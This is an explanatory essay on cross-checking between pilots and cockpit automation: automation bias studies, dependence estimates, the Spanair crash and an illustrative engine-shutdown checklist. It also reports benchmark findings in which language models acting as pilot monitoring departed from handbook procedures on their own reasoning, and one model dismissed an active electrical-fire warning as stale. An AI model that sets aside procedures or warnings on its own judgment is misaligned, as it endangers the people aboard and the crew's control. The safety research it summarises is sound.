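The designer should base the countdown on how long a slow check takes, not an average one. If half of all checks take longer than 12 seconds, a 12-second countdown will end too soon half the time. If a slow check takes 25 seconds but waiting becomes dangerous after 20, no countdown will work, and the designer has to choose another arrangement or make the check quicker.

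Real crews can need far longer than 12 seconds. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, selected the wrong radio beacon, and the aircraft began turning almost back the way it had come. Olson notes that they took nearly a minute to notice the turn, and the aircraft later hit a mountain. They were in a hurry and did not expect the turn, so tests in which pilots know what is coming may underestimate the time crews need.

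The form of the message also affects response time. In *An Investigation of Flight Deck Data Link in the Terminal Area*, Martin (2013) found that crews took longer to respond to air traffic control's text messages than to speech, and that longer messages led to more errors and requests for clarification. A short spoken "thrust lever one to idle" may therefore be quicker to check than a paragraph on a screen, if nobody is talking on the radio.

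Requiring consent does not make checking faster. If answering takes as long as pressing the stop button, eight requests still take 96 seconds of the pilot's time. The pilot can choose when to answer, such as after a radio call, but waiting delays the action. If the pilot is busy for 40 seconds, the lever moves after 52 seconds instead of 10. To save the pilot's attention, the designer has to reduce the number of requests. Three would take 36 seconds, which is a good reason to require consent only for the actions that need it.

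### The engine 1 checklist, redesigned

The table below applies the sorting to a case where engine 1 overheats in cruise. It assumes that one pilot is at the controls, the autopilot is holding the path, and there is no fire. The table is an illustration, not an approved procedure, and is not for use in an aircraft.

| Item | Who acts | Who confirms | Signal | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
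| 1. Start the checklist | Pilot | Machine | Pilot compares both engines' oil temperatures, says "engine one" and presses Start; machine repeats "engine one, high oil temperature" | Pilot silent: nothing moves and a chime repeats. Machine silent: pilot uses the paper checklist |
| 2. Set maximum continuous thrust on engine 2 | Pilot | Machine | Machine reads back the thrust it measures on engine 2 | Pilot checks the engine display before going on |
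| 3. Arrange and arm the descent, if needed | Pilot | Machine | Machine compares the autopilot's settings with the altitude the pilot has declared and says "descent armed" | Pilot checks the autopilot display before going on |
| 4. Move thrust lever 1 to idle | Machine | Pilot | Machine marks the lever and says "thrust lever one to idle"; pilot answers "thrust lever one, confirm" | Lever stays put; machine reminds the pilot once and keeps the item open |
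| 5. Choose between shutting down and leaving the engine at idle | Pilot | Machine | Machine shows the temperature trend and the systems a shutdown would cost, then repeats the pilot's choice | Engine stays at idle; machine alerts the pilot if the condition worsens |
| 6. Turn off engine master switch 1 | Machine unlocks the switch, pilot turns it | Both | Pilot touches the switch and says "engine master one"; machine checks the engine, repeats the words and releases the lock | Pilot silent: switch stays locked. Machine silent: pilot compares both engines again and uses the manual release |
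| 7. Start the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that can replace the lost generator | Machine | Pilot, by veto | Machine announces the start and counts down 20 seconds beside a Hold button | Machine starts the unit and reports the result |
| 8. Show the fuel page and watch the balance between tanks | Machine | Pilot, afterwards | Machine says "fuel page displayed" and reports any imbalance | Message stays on the display until the pilot acknowledges it |

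The pilot sets the thrust and the descent before anything happens to engine 1. This corrects the sequence that left one Cranfield pilot sinking below the assigned altitude. Under item 5, the pilot decides whether to keep the engine running, a decision the prototype had taken away. The pilot may reasonably keep it running if the temperature falls once the lever is at idle.

Items 4 and 6 use different arrangements because a pilot can quickly undo only one of them. The lever could arguably work by veto, since pushing it forward restores thrust within seconds. Consent is more cautious, because moving the wrong lever would leave the aircraft without useful thrust from its healthy engine. There is also probably time to wait for an answer if the engine is only moderately overheating. An engine manufacturer with data showing rapid damage might choose a veto instead.

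Only item 7 has a countdown, which lasts 20 seconds to allow for the 12-second check and an 8-second interruption. Starting the auxiliary power unit needlessly would do little harm. The pilot now has one timer to watch instead of eight, but must still take part in most of the other items. The redesign may therefore save little work overall, and its main benefit would be letting the pilot choose when to do the critical steps.

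The reply column would change if the pilot were out of the seat. No reply would come, and leaving the thrust lever alone could let the engine destroy itself. The machine might reasonably set thrust on engine 2, start any descent the aircraft needs, and then move lever 1 to idle and report it. It would leave the fuel on until the pilot came back. For a fire, the designer would have to sort the items again, because leaving the engine at idle when the pilot doesn't reply would no longer be safe.

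## Keeping the pilot's check of the machine effective

In the redesigned checklist, the pilot has to say "thrust lever one, confirm" before the machine moves the lever. Those words protect the aircraft only if the pilot has looked at the engine instruments first, and a pilot can easily say them without looking.

Suppose a pilot must approve 20 proposals from an intelligent assistant on every flight, mostly for routine items such as a new radio frequency, and one proposal in 10,000 is wrong. The pilot will see a wrong one about once in 500 flights. On the other 499, a careful check and a habitual "confirm" lead to the same result, and the habit takes less effort. After a few hundred flights, the pilot may be confirming as soon as the request sounds, without checking what it proposes. A more reliable assistant would make fewer wrong proposals, but it would also give the pilot less practice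 at refusing them.

### Wrong advice and missing advice

In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka distinguishes two errors that people make with automated aids. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a pilot might approve the machine's proposal to shut down engine 2 when engine 1 is the one overheating. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, the pilot might not notice engine 1's temperature rising because the machine gave no alert.

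Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's outputs or actions instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) note in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that people may do this even when the evidence contradicts the system. Complacency is closer to inattention, in that a person who has come to expect a system to work stops watching it closely.

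Researchers differ in how they relate these tendencies to the two errors. In *Automation bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both errors. They trace both to the same shortcut of using the automation's cues instead of searching carefully for information. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency.

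A designer can have the machine ask the pilot for confirmation before it acts. This can prevent an error of commission, because the pilot can reject the proposed action, but it does not prevent an error of omission, because a machine that has not detected a problem such as overheating will not propose a response.

### Following an aid that could be wrong

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students each completed eight trials of a simplified flying task, with each trial lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or when a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

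Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students who used it knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, of the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
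| Correct, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the total score, because the students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about 6 fewer where it was wrong. That is a net benefit if every event counts the same, as it did in this task. On a flight deck, a single wrong engine shutdown could outweigh many prompt responses to routine events.

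On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94, so a belief that it was nearly perfect does not explain why they followed it. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Skitka offers two explanations for errors of commission. People may act without looking for other evidence, or they may see it and give it too little weight. A procedure that makes the pilot look at the gauges addresses the first cause but may not correct the second.

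### Would a second person help?

An airline might try to solve the problem by keeping a second person involved, perhaps at a ground station. Skitka's second experiment tested a simple version of this with 144 other students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch the screen while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

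The pairs did no better than the students who worked alone. Across all groups, the average was 1.85 errors of omission and 3.25 errors of commission, out of six opportunities for each. The journal article *Automation bias and errors* (2000) likewise found that teams and people working alone were equally likely to miss events that the automation failed to report.

Skitka also varied the training and the display. Some students learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others learned that they had to. A third group also had to verify, and learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half of all the crews and individuals saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

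| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 |
| Explanation of the errors, and "you must verify" | 2.59 |

Only the explanation significantly reduced how often students followed wrong instructions, and students who received it still followed more than four in ten of them. It did not reduce errors of omission. The "Verify" prompt made no significant difference to either type of error.

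The pairs may have done poorly because people often put in less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites earlier work in which people made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. The pairs also watched the same screen and used the same aid, and the second student did not have to speak before the first pressed a button.

The experiment is therefore a better test of adding a second observer than of a proper cross-check, such as the Airbus exchange, in which the second pilot has to answer before the switch moves. With only 48 pairs and 48 individuals, it could also easily have missed a modest benefit, such as an improvement of half an error out of six.

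The evidence from professional pilots is less complete. A parallel simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center found that the bias persisted in two-pilot crews, so a second pilot does not eliminate it. The simulation had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not show whether a second pilot reduces the bias.

These experiments are more than 25 years old. Mohrmann (2026), in *Solving the brittleness problem*, still cites work from that period and argues that automation bias and complacency are becoming major barriers to safer airline flying. He presents a new concept of the pilot's role but no new experiment, so the paper neither confirms nor contradicts the result for crews. He thinks that years of emphasis on following procedures leave crews less able to make sense of an ambiguous failure. This concern also applies to confirmations, because a pilot can follow the procedure by saying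 "confirm" on cue without checking the machine.

### Stated trust is a poor guide

*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) gives reason to doubt that an airline could use a trust questionnaire to find pilots who are likely to check a machine too little. Seventeen US Army aviators, averaging about 2,200 flying hours, each did four trials of about five minutes, using the same kinds of desktop job as the experiment by Vogl and colleagues. They could hand any job to the automation at any time, and the system suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

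The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation and, after each trial, another about their trust in this system. Those who scored higher on the first tended to score higher on the second. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on. The researchers set its reliability at 70 per cent in two trials and 90 per cent in the other two, but this made no significant difference to how long the aviators used it.

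The type of task mattered more. The aviators handed over fuel tank management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but radio calls and system monitoring in only about 25 each. They were also more likely to accept a suggestion when they felt busy, with an average workload rating of 20.8 when they accepted and 15.9 when they did not. This could lead a busy pilot to accept a bad suggestion.

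Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to tell 70 per cent reliability from 90. Skitka's results point partly the other way, because students who thought bad instructions from the aid were more common also made fewer errors, although the summary in the report states the reverse. The Army researchers measured how much the aviators used the automation, not how well they checked it, and an aviator can leave a system on and still watch it closely. Ranes and colleagues suspect that many did, because using the automation improved the aviators' scores without making the work feel lighter.

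An airline that wants to know whether its pilots check a machine will therefore have to watch what they do when it is wrong.

### What a second check is worth

Even an attentive pilot may miss a machine's error if the fault that caused it also misled the pilot. A second check is more useful when it is independent, meaning that its errors do not share a cause with the errors it is meant to catch.

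Engineers in the nuclear industry have a method for estimating this. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It has five levels of dependence between one failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that a single formula covers all five. Applied to a pilot who checks a machine, it reads:

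chance that the pilot misses the machine's error = a + (1 − a) × k

Here k is the pilot's error rate when nothing connects the two failures, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. If the machine and the pilot each have an error rate of 1 per cent, the results are these:

| Dependence | a | THERP formula | Pilot misses the machine's error | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | k | 1% | 0.01% |
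| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + k) / 2 | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1% |

With independent checks, one action in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. This rises to 15 in 10,000 at moderate dependence and about 50 in 10,000 at high dependence. With no check it would be 100 in 10,000, so at high dependence the pilot's confirmation only halves the risk.

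We can think of a as the share of the machine's errors that are bound to mislead the pilot too. Suppose that half of the machine's wrong shutdown proposals come from a faulty oil-temperature sensor on engine 1, and that the pilot's display uses the same sensor. The reading will agree with those proposals however carefully the pilot checks it. The pilot therefore misses all of those errors and 1 per cent of the others, or 50.5 per cent of the total, which is the figure for high dependence.

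Even when every sensor is working correctly, a shared display can have a similar effect if the pilot looks only at the engine page and lever that the machine has highlighted.

The formula also explains why telling pilots to be more careful may achieve little. Suppose training cuts the pilot's error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If the checks are independent, the rate at which both fail falls tenfold. At high dependence, it falls only from 0.505 to 0.5005 per cent. The designer would gain far more by giving the pilot a second sensor to look at.

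The THERP values are judgements about successive human tasks in a nuclear plant. According to Yang and Park, the values had no documented technical basis, and the handbook recommended updating them as data became available. The industry has used them unchanged for more than four decades. A machine's failures also differ from a person's, because a software fault can produce the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions arise.

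Skitka's first experiment provides both rates the formula needs for a rough comparison. Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the critical events, and students whose aid had failed to announce those events missed 41 per cent. That makes a about 0.39, between moderate and high dependence. The gauges were accurate and in plain view, so the dependence came from the students' habits, not from a shared sensor. Airline pilots might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a pilot's check is independent merely because the right information is on the screen.

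Yang and Park have begun to estimate dependence from data on student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Their estimates for different pairs of actions ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Dependence was about 26 percentage points higher when both actions used the same part of the display, after allowing for five other factors. This is consistent with the argument about shared displays, but the analysis is preliminary. In the examples they give, each estimate rests on only one or two runs in which both actions failed.

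A newer method from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires the analyst to explain which factors connect two failures, as well as to give a probability. The explanation may be more useful to a cockpit designer than the probability, because naming a factor, such as a shared oil-temperature sensor, makes it clear what to change.

### Make the pilot read a value from somewhere else

A pilot cannot answer a request for a reading as automatically as a request to "confirm". Before moving thrust lever 1, the machine could ask the pilot for the oil pressure of both engines, without showing those values in its message. Oil thins as it gets hotter, so its pressure tends to fall. If the pressure on engine 1 is steady and matches engine 2, the pilot has reason to suspect the temperature sensor.

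The machine can compare the pilot's answer with its own measurement and hold the lever if the two differ. This would also catch a pilot who reads the wrong column.

Skitka's results indirectly support requiring pilots to read values aloud. Neither an order to verify nor a "Verify" prompt led to significantly fewer errors. Both relied on the student to look, whereas a spoken value is some evidence that the pilot has looked. For the same reason, the FAA prefers checklist answers that state a setting. But neither source includes a test of whether reading a value aloud works better than just saying "confirm", and a pilot can read out a number without thinking about what it means.

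Each reading also takes several seconds of looking and speaking, which a pilot hand-flying the aircraft may not have. If the value comes from an additional sensor, the manufacturer has to install and maintain it, and it can fail too. A false disagreement between the two sensors would then delay a necessary shutdown.

### Ask for fewer confirmations

If the assistant in the opening example asked the pilot to confirm only actions that are hard to undo, the pilot might fly for weeks without a request. A request would then be unusual enough to attract attention, and the pilot would be less likely to confirm it by reflex.

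The case for limiting confirmation requests rests mainly on how people behave with repeated checks. Dismukes and Berman observed that airline pilots sometimes answered routine checklist items without looking at the control. The Army aviators readily accepted suggestions when busy, which is another reason to avoid piling up requests during an emergency. Nobody in these studies varied the number of confirmations and counted how many wrong proposals got through, so designers have no tested limit.

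The drawback is that the pilot doesn't confirm the machine's other actions, and one that looks harmless can lead to a dangerous one. Opening a checklist changes nothing on the aircraft, so a designer might well let the machine do it alone. But if the machine opens the checklist for the wrong engine, every later request will repeat the same mistake. The pilot therefore needs to confirm the choice of engine, even though no control moves.

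Pilots will also be less practised at answering a request they rarely see. The procedure should therefore use the same words and buttons for every critical action, so that the way to answer is familiar.

### Show the evidence before the recommendation

A pilot who sees the message "shut down engine 1" before checking the instruments may look mainly for signs that the machine is right. The designer can instead have the display show both engines' readings side by side and have the pilot name the engine with the problem before the machine shows its choice. If the two answers differ, the system leaves both engines' controls where they are.

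This addresses both of Skitka's explanations for errors of commission, because the pilot has to look at the evidence and commit to an answer before there is any advice to defer to. The redesigned checklist already starts this way, with the pilot comparing the oil temperatures and saying "engine one" before the machine repeats it.

No experiment described here compared the two orders in a cockpit, so the remedy is plausible but untested. It is also hard to apply completely, because an oil-temperature warning usually identifies the engine and the pilot sees it before the assistant acts. The designer could keep the pilot's answer fairly independent by having the pilot judge from readings that did not trigger the warning, such as oil pressure and vibration.

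The delay matters most in a fire, when the pilot may need the machine's diagnosis at once. Pilots can also be wrong on their own, as the crew at Kegworth was, and a pilot who has just said "engine two" aloud may be reluctant to change that answer. The remedy therefore works only if the pilot has a quick, routine way to take back the first answer.

### Practise with a machine that is wrong

Pilots who have only seen a machine succeed have never had to reject one of its proposals, so instructors can insert test errors in a simulator. For example, the machine might propose shutting down the healthy engine, make a correct proposal at the wrong moment, or make no proposal when an engine overheats.

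The training in Skitka's second experiment reduced errors of commission by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions. It explained the errors to students without having them experience the errors first. Experience may be more effective, since other research on automated aids suggests that people change their behaviour more after an aid fails than after a run of successes. Wickens and colleagues studied the first failure after a long period of correct operation. An airline pilot would face the same situation when an assistant made its first bad proposal in service. Test errors let pilots experience that first failure safely.

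Skitka measured the students' errors in the same session as their training, so nobody knows how long the benefit would have lasted. An airline would probably have to repeat the exercise, which would take simulator time from other training. If instructors plant an error in every session, pilots will learn to look for one in the simulator and may relax again on an ordinary flight. Instructors should therefore plant errors without warning and leave them out of many sessions.

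Inserting too many errors to test pilots could teach them to reject good proposals. An instructor should count needless refusals as well as missed errors, because a pilot who refuses everything will pass a test that contains only wrong proposals. Instructors should not insert test errors into critical actions on a real flight, because a pilot who believed a false request to cut the fuel might find the manual release and do so.

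### When the machine raises no alert

All of these changes except the last depend on the machine to start the exchange. If it does not detect the overheating, the pilot gets no reading to call out and no proposal to question. The training that made Skitka's students less likely to follow wrong instructions did not help them notice events the aid had missed.

The aircraft's existing warning system can cover part of this gap if the designer keeps it separate from the assistant. An assistant that takes over filtering alerts could suppress the warning that would have revealed its own mistake. Separate systems may sometimes annoy the pilot with two alerts for one fault, but if one system fails, the other still works.

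Pilots also need a reason to check the engine instruments when nothing seems wrong. On long flights, crews record their fuel at intervals, and they could record both engines' oil temperatures and pressures at the same time. Comparing the entries would show a slow rise that a glance might miss. However, this adds to the workload of a pilot alone in cruise, who may be tempted to copy the previous line when tired late at night.

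## Making the machine check the pilot

In the redesigned engine-shutdown checklist, the machine compares the pilot's words, "engine master one", with the engine readings before it releases the switch. It can do this because the pilot announces the action first. Pilots announce few of their other actions, so the machine has to assess those from its sensor readings and its information about the flight. Machine checks fall roughly into four kinds, listed here in order of difficulty.

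| What the machine checks | What it must know | An error it could catch when engine 1 overheats | An error it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position of a control | Where the control is, and where it should be at this stage | Master switch 1 is still on when the pilot closes the checklist | Shutting down an engine that could have stayed at idle |
| A value against limits | The safe range for the present weight, height and weather | The pilot selects an altitude the aircraft cannot hold on one engine | A wrong altitude within the safe range |
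| Actions against the procedure | Which checklist applies, what the pilot has done, and which orders are safe | The pilot reaches for the fuel before setting thrust on engine 2 | The wrong checklist, followed correctly |
| Actions against the pilot's intention | What the pilot is trying to achieve | The pilot means to stop the overheating engine but reaches for switch 2 | A wrong aim, carried out correctly |

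### Sensing the position of a control

A take-off configuration warning is a check of the first kind. CIAIAC, Spain's civil aviation accident investigation commission, describes the one on the McDonnell Douglas MD-82 in *Report A-032/2008*, its report on the 2008 Spanair accident at Madrid, approved in 2011. The system monitors seven items, including the parking brake and the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that add lift at low speed. If the pilots push both throttles forward on the ground with one of these items wrongly set, a horn sounds and a synthetic voice names the item.

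The machine needs a correct setting to compare with the sensed position. For the slats, this is fixed, because they must not be retracted. The MD-82 compares the flap setting with a value that the pilots dial into a small calculator in the cockpit. If they dial in the wrong take-off value and then set the flaps to match, the flap warning does not sound.

Electronic checklists on airliners such as the Boeing 787 apply the same idea to individual items. The system marks an item complete when it senses the control in the required position, and the pilots tick off the items it cannot sense. A pilot cannot complete a sensed item by saying "checked" out of habit. But the sensor may show only where the switch is, so a master switch can read "off" while the fuel valve it controls is stuck open.

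### Madrid, 2008

On 20 August 2008 a Spanair MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted. It stalled as it left the ground and crashed ten seconds later, and 154 of the 172 people on board died.

The pilots had already taxied to the runway once that afternoon. They turned back because a probe that measures the outside air temperature was reading far too high, and they were late by the time technicians released the aircraft. CIAIAC identifies four occasions on which the crew could then have set the flaps or noticed that they were up:

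1. After the engines started, the first officer should have set the flaps. He usually did so when the captain asked, and this time the captain didn't ask.
2. The flaps were the last item on the next checklist. Before the first officer could read it out, the captain told him to request permission to taxi.
3. The crew skipped the take-off briefing, which includes the flap setting.
4. As the aircraft turned onto the runway, the first officer read out "eleven", the planned flap angle, although the indicator almost certainly showed the flaps up. The captain was lining up the aircraft and had to look outside.

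The take-off warning should have caught the error but did not sound. It works only if it receives a signal that the aircraft is on the ground. On the MD-82, the relay that carries this signal also keeps the temperature probe's heater off until the aircraft is flying, so a hot probe on the ground can indicate a faulty relay. When investigators simulated a loss of power to this relay on a similar aircraft, the warning failed, and the only abnormal reading was a high probe temperature.

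But when they tested the relay recovered from the wreckage, they found no fault that would have silenced the warning, and the crash and fire had destroyed much of the wiring. CIAIAC could not establish why the system failed. If the relay was responsible, one faulty part made the crew return to the stand, which upset their routine, and also disabled the system that should have warned them about what they then forgot. In that case, the crew's check and the machine's check were not independent, though a designer would probably have assumed they were.

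Regulators had classed the warning as a non-essential backup to the crew, so it had no second channel and no way to alert the pilots if it failed. Spanair's procedures required crews to test it only before the first flight of the day. Since 1987, when another MD-82 crashed at Detroit after a similar double failure, the manufacturer had recommended testing it before every flight. CIAIAC suggests that the silence at Madrid convinced the pilots that the flaps were set. When the aircraft did not climb, the first officer announced an engine failure.

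These warnings have also worked. In a NASA database, CIAIAC found 52 reports of take-off warnings on flights that did not end in an accident. Pilots submit these reports voluntarily, so the figure does not show how often the warnings succeed.

A sensed checklist might have helped at the second step, because the flap item would have stayed open on the display after the captain's interruption. The checklist would need a sensor and circuit separate from the take-off warning's, or one fault could disable both.

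### Comparing a value with limits

Suppose the aircraft can hold 24,000 feet on one engine and the pilot selects 28,000. A machine that has the aircraft's weight and the air temperature can calculate the limit and warn the pilot before the speed starts to fall. But if air traffic control has cleared the aircraft to 22,000 feet and the pilot selects 20,000, a check against the aircraft's limits will find nothing wrong, because the aircraft can fly at either height, even though another aircraft may be at 20,000. To catch this error, the machine needs the controller's instruction, which is usually given by radio.

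Many limit warnings also come late, when the aircraft is already close to danger. At Madrid, a "bank angle" warning sounded in addition to the stall warnings. It was correct, but CIAIAC thinks the combination may have absorbed the pilots' attention and kept them from recognising the stall.

### Comparing actions with the procedure

A machine can compare the pilot's actions with a fixed list of steps, but it would then object whenever the pilot used a different safe order. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, use a more flexible method to mark language models on emergency procedures for two light aircraft. They turned clauses in the aircraft handbooks into three kinds of rule:

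- Never make a certain setting, such as one that would restart an engine after a fire.
- Do not make a setting under certain conditions, such as restoring electrical power before an electrical fire is out.
- Establish something within the first few actions, such as the best gliding speed after an engine failure.

The program records a breach even if the model later puts the control back, because a brief error can still do harm. For the engine 1 checklist, a designer could write a rule such as "do not turn off a master switch while the other engine is producing no thrust". This rule would catch the most dangerous error regardless of the order of the steps.

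The rules of Yuan and colleagues work so well partly because they run in a simulation, where the program can read directly whether the fire is out. On an aircraft, it would have to rely on sensors. Writing the rules is also a lot of work. Yuan and colleagues needed 40 rules to cover 12 procedures for two simple aircraft.

Even a complete set of rules covers only what the machine can register. If the checklist requires the pilot to look at the oil pressure, the machine can record the answer but not whether the pilot looked. The machine must also detect when the checklist itself no longer fits the situation, as happened to the crew of the damaged Qantas A380.

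### Working out what the pilot intends

A pilot who pulls thrust lever 1 back to idle may be about to shut the engine down, or may be trying to reduce vibration or find out which engine is causing it. A machine that tries to infer the pilot's intention has to keep track of these possibilities and check which one fits the next action. Waiting until the pilot reaches for the master switch makes the inference more reliable but leaves less time to warn the pilot.

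At Kegworth, the pilots intended to shut down the right-hand engine and did so, but the damaged engine was the left one. A machine that correctly inferred their intention and compared it only with their actions would have found no error. To catch the mistake, it would have had to recognise that they were trying to stop the damaged engine, and compare their choice with the vibration readings for both engines.

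The machine can avoid much of this guesswork if the pilot names the engine aloud, as in the redesigned checklist. The TransAsia pilot named engine 1 before pulling it back, and a system that could interpret speech could have compared his words with the propeller signal from engine 2. The machine would then need to infer what a pilot intends only when the pilot acts without speaking, which is most likely in a hurry.

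### Assistants for a pilot flying alone

*Enabling Civil Single-Pilot Operations*, a review by Puca and Guglieri (2024), identifies two main approaches in research on digital flight assistants. The older one comes from military aviation and tracks whether the pilot departs from a set sequence of tasks. The newer one is designed to estimate the pilot's mental state from physiological signals. For instance, *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a language model that adapts its guidance to the pilot's brain activity.

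Both approaches aim to let automation take over tasks when the pilot is overloaded or incapacitated. For cross-checking, the second is useful mainly for indicating when errors are more likely, since a high stress reading cannot show that the pilot is holding the wrong switch.

Several projects have built or simulated an assistant without measuring whether it catches errors. In *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*, Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues had a hidden person play the assistant in an A320 simulator. Twenty-two pilots flew alone to Bremen, with little fuel, a blocked runway, a change of wind and an electrical failure. Some had no assistant, and others had one that answered requests, volunteered information, or volunteered it with reasons. The assistant could speak and show cues in augmented-reality glasses but could not press buttons.

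Pilots rated their own awareness highest with the assistant that gave reasons, averaging 22 compared with 15.1 for ordinary two-pilot crews. Neither this difference nor the differences in workload were statistically significant, but with only five to seven pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Minaskan and colleagues leave monitoring of the pilot to a future version with real AI.

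Stanford University and the US Air Force have tested an iPad assistant that searches manuals and returns guidance within seconds. Twenty-four test-pilot students flew a Learjet 25 through staged problems with and without it. The researchers set out to measure workload, decisions and the diagnosis of unclear failures. When FlightGlobal described the trial, they were still analysing the results and planned to publish them in an academic paper. A better diagnosis could prevent a wrong shutdown, but an assistant that only answers questions will not detect a mistake if the pilot doesn't ask.

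*LeRAAT* (2025) demonstrates a similar idea in a desktop flight simulator, where a language model gives advice based on live flight data, weather and the aircraft's manuals, and presents its findings as early steps. In *Implementation of Human–AI Teaming in the Single Pilot Operations Era*, Pechlivanis, Ziakkas and colleagues (2026) write that designers increasingly intend AI copilots to cross-check the flight path and flag conflicts between the pilot's intention and the aircraft's state. They argue from what a pilot loses by flying alone and give no figures for errors caught.

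*Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM)* (2025) describes a test of an augmented-reality assistant. One participant flew the same task three times as copilot, and the mission computer logged every departure from the required actions. In one procedure, the error rate fell from over 70 per cent on the first attempt to zero on the second, while errors appeared in another procedure that had gone better before. The log helped the developers see where guidance was failing. But it counted every departure as an error, so it doesn't measure how often a live version would interrupt a pilot who was doing nothing wrong.

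### Language models as pilot monitoring

Yuan and colleagues gave 12 language models the role of pilot monitoring in 73 emergency tasks. Some tasks were engine failures and fires on a twin-engined Piper, where the model had to pick the correct engine. The pilot flying gave an instruction at the start, then took no further part. Each model attempted every task three times, reading instruments, moving simulated controls and deciding when it had finished.

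The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, met every goal without breaking a safety rule in 72.6 per cent of its runs, while the weakest did so in 12.3 per cent. The best model succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. In two-thirds of all failed runs, the model achieved the critical result, such as restarting the engine, but left another required item undone.

The models had neither the handbook procedures nor a checklist to look up, so an assistant with the written checklist could do much better. The test also measures how well a model carries out a procedure itself. No pilot made an error for it to catch. Still, some of the failures would matter in a checker:

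- For 10 of the 12 models, more than half of the steps they left out were steps they had performed in another run of the same task. A model that forgets a step unpredictably may also fail to notice when the pilot forgets it.
- In 39 per cent of the failed runs that the researchers examined closely, the model gave a reason for departing from the handbook. As a checker, it might challenge a pilot who was following the handbook correctly.
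- One model read an active electrical-fire warning, decided that it was probably left over from a fire already out, and carried on.

Several models also gave the same wrong reasons. On the 20 tasks from the procedures where this happened most, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40 per cent of its runs, compared with 80 per cent on comparison tasks. A designer therefore cannot assume that a second language model, even one from another company, is an independent check on the first.

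The fixed rules that graded the models may be a better starting point for a cockpit than the models themselves. The rules flagged a safety violation by a model in 296 of 2,628 runs, and they always produce the same result for the same actions. A language model could still be useful for turning the pilot's speech into a form those rules can check.

A similar combination exists for air traffic control. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a system that transcribes radio calls, uses a language model to extract their meaning, and applies formal rules to detect deviations from procedure. On real traffic it achieved an F1 score of 0.85, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of deviations caught. If the two shares were equal, each would be 85 per cent.

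That result does measure error detection, but on the radio rather than in a cockpit. The score changed with the language model even when the rules and recordings stayed the same, and the more accurate model was too slow for live use. An F1 score also depends on how common errors are in the recordings. If errors were rarer, the same system would perform worse because a larger share of its alerts would be false.

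### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose pilots get 1 action in 1,000 wrong. A machine catches 95 per cent of the wrong actions and mistakenly flags 1 per cent of the correct ones. For 100,000 actions, the results are:

| | Wrong actions | Correct actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine raises an alert | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| Machine stays silent | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

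Only 95 of the 1,094 alerts, or about 9 per cent, point to a real error. The machine is right about 99 per cent of the time, but there are so many correct actions that even a small share of them produces most of the alerts. In general:

share of alerts that are true = e × c / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

Here e is the share of actions that are wrong, c is the share of wrong actions the machine catches, and f is the share of correct actions it flags. Changing one figure at a time shows which matters most:

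| Wrong actions | Wrong actions caught | Correct actions flagged | Alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.01% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 1% |

Flagging fewer correct actions changes the result far more than catching every error, which has little effect. A developer who reports only how many errors a system catches therefore leaves out the more important number, which is how many correct actions it flags.

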